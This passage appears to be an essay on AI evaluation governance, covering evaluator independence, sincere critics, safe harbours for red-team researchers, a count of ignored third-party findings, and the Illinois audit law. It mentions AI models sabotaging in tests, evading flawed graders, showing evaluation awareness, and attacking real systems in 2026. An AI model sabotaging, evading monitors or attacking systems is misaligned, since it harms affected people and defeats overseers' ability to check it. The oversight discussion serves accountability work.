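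Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund, with the first money coming from members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. An evaluator paid from this fund would depend less on any one company but would still depend on the industry. It might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed all of the companies, such as a fault in a test they all use. The fund's managers should therefore be independent of its donors, and the companies should commit their money for several years.

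Audit firms in other industries often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of their fees. If its clients were all the same size, a firm would need at least ten to meet the 10% limit, or seven to meet the 15% limit. Few companies develop frontier AI, so *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a higher limit may be necessary unless auditors also find other work. It recommends that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, but would allow former employees who haven't completed the usual waiting period to work on narrow technical questions.

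Using several evaluators is a good safeguard only if they don't all depend on the same people. If three evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If there is also a 10% chance that pressure from a shared funder keeps all three quiet, the chance that nobody reports the flaw rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 10.7%. A fourth evaluator with the same funder would barely reduce that chance, but one with different funding and no contract might reduce it a lot.

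### Critics who really disagree

An evaluator can be financially independent and still agree with the company about almost everything. A common remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the group whatever they personally think.

In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that included someone who sincerely disagreed with the majority with groups that included someone playing devil's advocate. In the devil's advocate groups, the other members either knew that this person privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that they disagreed with it, or didn't know their view. Sincere dissent stimulated better thinking than any of these three versions of the role. In related work that year, Nemeth's group found signs that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

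People can treat a devil's advocate's objections as part of an exercise and stop worrying about them when it ends. Sincere critics will probably keep asking until they get a satisfactory answer, and they have often thought about the problem for longer.

Assigned criticism still seems better than none. In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on decision-making, Charles Schwenk found that groups made better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they relied on expert advice that nobody challenged. This doesn't conflict with Nemeth's result, which came from comparing devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. Both sets of experiments used short, artificial tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about specialists who spend weeks examining an AI evaluation.

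If the results carry over, a company should look for critics who have already objected to its tool. Anthropic could, for example, ask cheema to review its next measurement of evaluation awareness, or ask Mowshowitz whether its next biology threshold is clear enough. It already has an internal Alignment Stress-Testing team, which reviewed the pilot sabotage report and saw the unredacted version. Its members may well have sincere doubts, but because Anthropic employs them, they have more to lose by voicing those doubts than an outsider has by repeating a published objection.

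Sincere critics have conflicts of interest too. Someone who has spent a year calling a test worthless would be embarrassed to find that it works. The company should therefore ask the critic to write down in advance what evidence would convince them that the test works, as in an adversarial collaboration, and let a third party judge whether the company has provided it. The company should also invite people who doubt the test for different reasons. A test can exaggerate danger as well as hide it, and a panel of people who all expect danger may not look hard for exaggeration.

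Companies may be reluctant to show secrets to somebody who distrusts them. Merging companies have a similar fear, and they can use a "clean team", whose members may read a rival's confidential documents as long as they take no part in decisions where the information would give them an unfair advantage. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests adapting this for AI, or having auditors read the most sensitive material at the company's offices. A hostile critic could work under the same rules as a friendly one, provided the rules limit which secrets the critic can reveal but not which conclusions.

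### Protecting critics nobody invited

Many useful critics will never get a contract. They can test a company's public models, but only through accounts that the company can close. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research*, which reviewed the policies of seven large AI companies, explains that companies also block certain requests and limit what their models can do, which can keep researchers from finding safety problems.

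A safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish research done in good faith. A legal safe harbour protects researchers from lawsuits by the company, and a technical one protects their accounts from suspension. Critics need both, because legal protection won't let them finish a study if they lose access halfway through.

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed adding this protection to a wider system for reporting flaws in AI models. Researchers would use a standard report and follow agreed rules of conduct, and companies would run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw. A shared system would pass each report to every developer it might affect, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. Experts at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* also called for legal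 protection and standard practices.

Legal protection for critics can be cheaper than a bounty, because a critic who fears a legal bill may want a much larger reward or may not report a flaw they have already found.

A company's promise can't protect a researcher from prosecutors or from other organisations whose systems the research damages. It also shouldn't excuse recklessness, especially after models under test attacked real systems in 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that policymakers and developers protect only researchers who follow established good practice, so that people harmed by careless testing can still seek compensation. Someone other than the company should decide whether a critic met that standard, because the company could otherwise call any embarrassing research irresponsible.

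Safe harbour also gives a critic no private information. An uninvited researcher may show that a public model can do something its evaluators said it couldn't, but may have no way to find out whether the evaluators used weak prompts, bad tasks or a faulty grader. The company could then give that researcher the transcripts from its own test, which would be a fairly easy way to bring in a critic who has already found a problem.

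## When critics are right, does anyone act on it?

A company that promises not to punish its critics can still ignore them. In November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two colleagues published a count of how often AI companies had visibly acted on outsiders' findings. Their paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

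| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that might be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific, proportionate public response | 25 (14%) |
| Significant findings without one | 154 (86%) |

To be among the 211, a finding had to rest on empirical evidence and concern an identifiable model or developer. Casper and colleagues used developers' published safety frameworks to judge whether a finding described a possible hazard. This was sensible, because companies can't easily dismiss a kind of danger they have listed themselves.

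A response counted only if the company took a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the step publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. The step had to be proportionate, which takes some judgement to assess. The 154 may therefore include cases where a company responded too vaguely or too weakly to count.

Policymakers did little better. Casper and colleagues documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

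### What the count leaves out

A company may fix a problem without telling anyone, because describing a new safeguard can help people get around it and admitting that an outsider prompted the change can be embarrassing. Similarly, METR released its larger set of tasks without linking it to the criticism it had received. Under the Belfer Center's rule, those critics would count as having received no response, even though METR had addressed one of their main complaints.

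Private testing probably also makes the companies look worse. If an evaluator reports a flaw before a model's release and the company fixes it, the flaw may never appear in a public report, so the published findings would disproportionately be ones that nobody fixed. Companies also had less than three months to respond to the most recent findings before the study came out.

Still, companies would need to have dealt privately with at least 110 of the 154 for the true share of neglected findings to be below a quarter. That is possible, but outsiders cannot check it. Other developers whose models may have the same problem also learn nothing from a private repair.

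Casper also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with many others. That paper calls for more outside auditing, and the new study recommends formal duties to respond. It would help if a second team, ideally including a sceptic, coded the same reports without seeing the first team's answers.

The study covers models and developers, so it is only indirect evidence about criticism of tests. Companies might respond to criticism of their tests more often, because a faulty grader is usually easier to fix than a dangerous model. OpenAI adopted about half of METR's recommendations on the gpt-oss tests, though it had asked for them. But journalists and politicians take an interest in a model that helps with cyberattacks, and rarely in a faulty grader. Academics and non-profits also build many of the tests, and they may respond differently from companies. The 86% figure is therefore not a usable estimate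 of how often test makers ignore criticism of their tests.

### How science treats its own critics

Scientists have studied what happens to criticism for longer, and their evidence is more relevant to flawed tests because it concerns published methods and results. In 2011 Jeannette Banobi and colleagues looked at seven prominent fisheries papers that other researchers had rebutted. F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011) reports that the seven papers had 2,982 citations, while their 24 rebuttals had 323. On average, an original paper received 17 times as many citations a year as a rebuttal.

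The rebuttals didn't seem to harm the original papers either. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On?* (2011), Banobi and colleagues found no decline in citations of any of the seven papers afterwards, and only about 5% of the citations were critical. Some researchers cited a rebuttal as though it supported the paper it disputed.

One of the disputed claims was a projection that fish stocks would collapse by the middle of the century. Its lead author later joined many of the critics in a paper that reversed the projection and predicted that stocks would rebuild in five of ten well-studied ecosystems. A 2010 news story still claimed that people would eat fish stocks to extinction by 2050, without mentioning the joint paper or any of the 11 rebuttals. Even when critics and authors agree, the people who use the original claim may not hear about it.

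Seven papers from one field are a small sample, and all of them appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, whose prestige may have protected them. Citations also measure belief imperfectly. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, a study of papers criticising the Hawthorne effect (the idea that people behave differently because they know they are being studied), points out that readers who accept a criticism may stop mentioning the subject, in which case they never cite the rebuttal. But if many fisheries scientists had done this, citations of the original papers should have fallen.

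The Hawthorne study also shows how badly later papers can misrepresent a criticism. Of 197 papers that endorsed the Hawthorne effect while citing one critical article, 189 cited the article as support for the effect. Most likely, the researchers who cited it hadn't read it or hadn't understood it.

Failed replications have a somewhat clearer effect. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022), Paul von Hippel followed 98 psychology articles from 2008 that other researchers tried to replicate in a project published in 2015. Failed replications reduced later citations by only 5% to 9% compared with successful ones, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited the replication attempt.

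*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) used a larger sample of 228 papers and estimated an average decline of 14% over 14 years, with the effect growing over time. The two results are compatible, since von Hippel's estimate was too imprecise to exclude a modest decline. Citations would probably fall by more than 14% if most readers knew about the failed replication, so many readers probably don't know about it. Even if they all knew, citations shouldn't fall to zero after one failed replication, because the replication may be the study that was wrong.

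Retraction reduces citations much more than rebuttal does. *Self-correction in science* found that retraction cut a paper's citations by more than half in the following years. However, *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* found that about 30% of the cited papers in its sample had more citations after retraction than before. Retracted papers tend to have worse faults than papers that receive a rebuttal, so the two effects aren't strictly comparable. One plausible reason for the difference is that a retraction notice is attached to the paper, while a reader has to go looking for a rebuttal.

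The Association for Psychological Science's *A Little Help to “Self-Correction”* explains that von Hippel wants journals to require authors to cite replications alongside the original findings, and search engines to rank replications higher. AI evaluators could do something similar with little effort. The page that presents a benchmark could list the unresolved criticisms of it, and a developer that cites the benchmark in a system card could be expected to cite the criticisms too. METR's notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable was useful partly because it appeared on the same page as the measurements.

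### When authors reply and nothing changes

Journals often make it hard to publish criticism. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2022) examined 330 leading journals and found that 37% offered no way to submit a critique. Among journals that set limits, the median was 1,000 words and 12 weeks after publication. The New England Journal of Medicine allowed letters of only 175 words, and the Lancet allowed only two weeks. Such deadlines make little sense for AI tests, since critics may notice a fault only when a stronger model exposes it.

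Hardwicke and colleagues then took a random sample of 2,066 articles from the journals that did accept criticism. Only 39 articles (1.9%) had critiques linked to them, 58 in total. The articles' authors replied to 44 of the critiques, and in 41 of those replies they said their conclusions were unchanged. Two critiques led to a correction.

Some of those authors were probably right. Most of the critiques were short, and 51 of the 58 contained no new data or analysis, so they may have given the authors little reason to change their minds. Hardwicke and colleagues didn't judge whether the replies were justified. But only four replies contained a new analysis and two contained new data, so most authors defended their conclusions without testing them again.

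The authors replied to 76% of the critiques, but hardly anything changed. If AI companies were required to reply to critics, a response rate that high would look excellent even if they changed just as little, so a useful rule has to specify what counts as a reply.

### Making a maker answer

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a sabotage test 500 times, and its automatic grader flags sabotage in 12 of them, or 2.4%. An outside critic checks 100 randomly chosen runs that the grader marked as safe and finds sabotage in four. If sabotage is equally common in the other runs marked safe, the grader missed about 20 cases in all, and the true rate is around 6.3%.

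Whether this matters depends on a threshold that the company should have published before the test. Suppose it had said that it would withdraw its conclusion if the rate reached 5%. The critic's estimate is higher than that, but it comes from only 100 runs, and its 95% interval extends from about 4% to 12%. Because that interval includes rates on both sides of the threshold, neither the company nor the critic can honestly say yet whether the conclusion holds, and somebody has to grade all 500 runs again. Without a threshold set in advance, the company could admit the fault, repair the grader and then decide that 6.3% was acceptable.

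The company could keep a public register of criticisms, with an entry like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criticism | The grader missed sabotage in 4 of 100 runs that it had marked as safe |
| Effect on the conclusion | The company withdraws it if the corrected rate is 5% or higher |
| Person who decides | The head of evaluations |
| Decision, due in 14 days | Accept, partly accept or refuse, with reasons |
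| Repair, due in 45 days | Correct the grader and grade all 500 runs again |
| Follow-up | The critic checks a new random sample of 100 runs |

The reasons for a refusal are the most valuable part of the register. A company will sometimes be right to refuse, for example because a repair would take months and could not plausibly move the result past the threshold. If the reasons are public, other people can judge them and see whether a company gives the same vague reason for refusing ten different criticisms.

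A named person should be responsible for each criticism, because it can otherwise pass between teams until the model is out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes a standard evaluation report that would name the team that answers challenges and link to a form for submitting them. The developer would also publish its criteria and timelines for deciding on challenges. Confirmed findings should lead to a correction or a further evaluation.

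If a company has only two weeks to both decide what to do about a criticism and make the repair, it will tend to revise its wording instead of running new experiments. Setting separate deadlines avoids this, because the company has to commit to a decision quickly but can take a reasonable time to do the work.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a fuller procedure for auditing research inside an AI company. The auditors first share a draft with the researchers, who have a fixed period to request corrections. Anyone who still disagrees with the published findings can appeal to a review board. If the research doesn't pass, the company must address the findings by a deadline, and the audit names the part of the company responsible. The auditors then return to check only the required repairs. The procedure also protects the researchers from retaliation,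 which should make them more willing to admit mistakes.

The follow-up is easy to skip, but it is the only step that shows whether a promised fix worked. A corrected grader may miss a different kind of sabotage, or flag harmless runs. In the example, checking another 100 runs would take the critic about as long as the first check did. If the critic finds no missed sabotage, the rate among the runs marked as safe could still be as high as 3%, by the same 3/n rule that applies to reviewers with a perfect score. That might be good enough for a threshold of 5%, depending on how much sabotage the new grader found.

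The company shouldn't be able to close the entry alone. Journals have the same conflict of interest when they handle criticism of papers they have published. Hardwicke told Times Higher Education that journals could appoint an independent editor to handle critiques, corrections and retractions. An AI company could give this job to an outside evaluator, who could also keep the confidential version of any entry the company can't safely publish.

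### A parallel from drug safety

Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with established oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently.

In drug regulation, complaints can trigger an investigation before anyone has proved a fault. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm from drugs and medical devices already on sale. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) explains that products with repeated complaints get a second inspection. A single report is weak evidence, because patients fall ill for many reasons, but inspectors can use a cluster of reports to decide where to look. *Outsider Oversight* also cites research finding that a similar database for vaccines predicts real safety problems.

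A shared register for AI tests could work the same way, without any single group having to spend a week proving its case. Suppose 40 research groups use a benchmark. If its grader is sound, each group has a 5% chance of complaining about it in a given year, because of a misunderstanding or a bug in the group's own code. If the grader is faulty, the chance is 20%. A rule that five complaints in a year trigger an outside inspection would catch a faulty grader about 92% of the time and cause an unnecessary inspection of a sound one about 5% of the time. These are binomial probabilities based on invented complaint rates.

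The calculation assumes that the groups complain independently. Five groups repeating the same social media post would count as one complaint, and five reports written by the same AI model might too. The method also needs a test with many users, so it would suit Humanity's Last Exam but not Anthropic's employee survey, which nobody outside the company could run.

More importantly, a drug company can't use a busy launch as a reason to decline an FDA inspection. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes independent evaluation of AI as dependent on the goodwill of a small group of companies. Register entries could embarrass a company that ignores them, but only a contract or a law could force it to answer.

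### What the current rules require

Illinois has gone furthest among the American states in requiring outside audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that the laws in California and New York require no such audit.

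The Illinois audit mainly checks whether the developer obeys the law. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports any material deviations from the requirements, assesses the developer's internal controls and recommends improvements to how it ensures compliance. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The audit provisions don't require the developer to adopt the recommendations, explain why it refused or let the auditor check whether a problem has been fixed.

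An auditor could also find full compliance at a company whose tests are poor. The law requires a developer to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess its models against them, but it doesn't require the auditor to verify that the assessments measure what they should. A good auditor might raise the problem anyway, and publication would put some pressure on the company to respond.

The Act might also help critics indirectly, because it forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer may find it harder to use that exception if it keeps citing a test after an outsider has demonstrated a serious fault in it. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so a critic whom the company ignores can't sue under it.

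The Illinois Act also lets a developer comply by meeting a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's emergency management agency has designated. Among other conditions, the federal rules must require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones or stricter. They don't have to require developers to answer the auditor's findings, so a developer that took the federal route might still have no duty to reply to its critics.

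Illinois already uses one of the devices from the register for a different purpose, requiring a developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish its justification within 30 days. Legislators could require the same for each recommendation a developer refuses.

Illinois's AI safety law obliges developers to comply with the frameworks they write, and each framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks. A developer could already promise in its framework to answer every serious criticism of its tests within a fixed time. From 2028 the auditor would probably have to check whether it had kept that promise. Breaking it could bring a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). For any company large enough to need an audit, $1 million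 is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the company might worry more about the published finding that it had broken its own rule.
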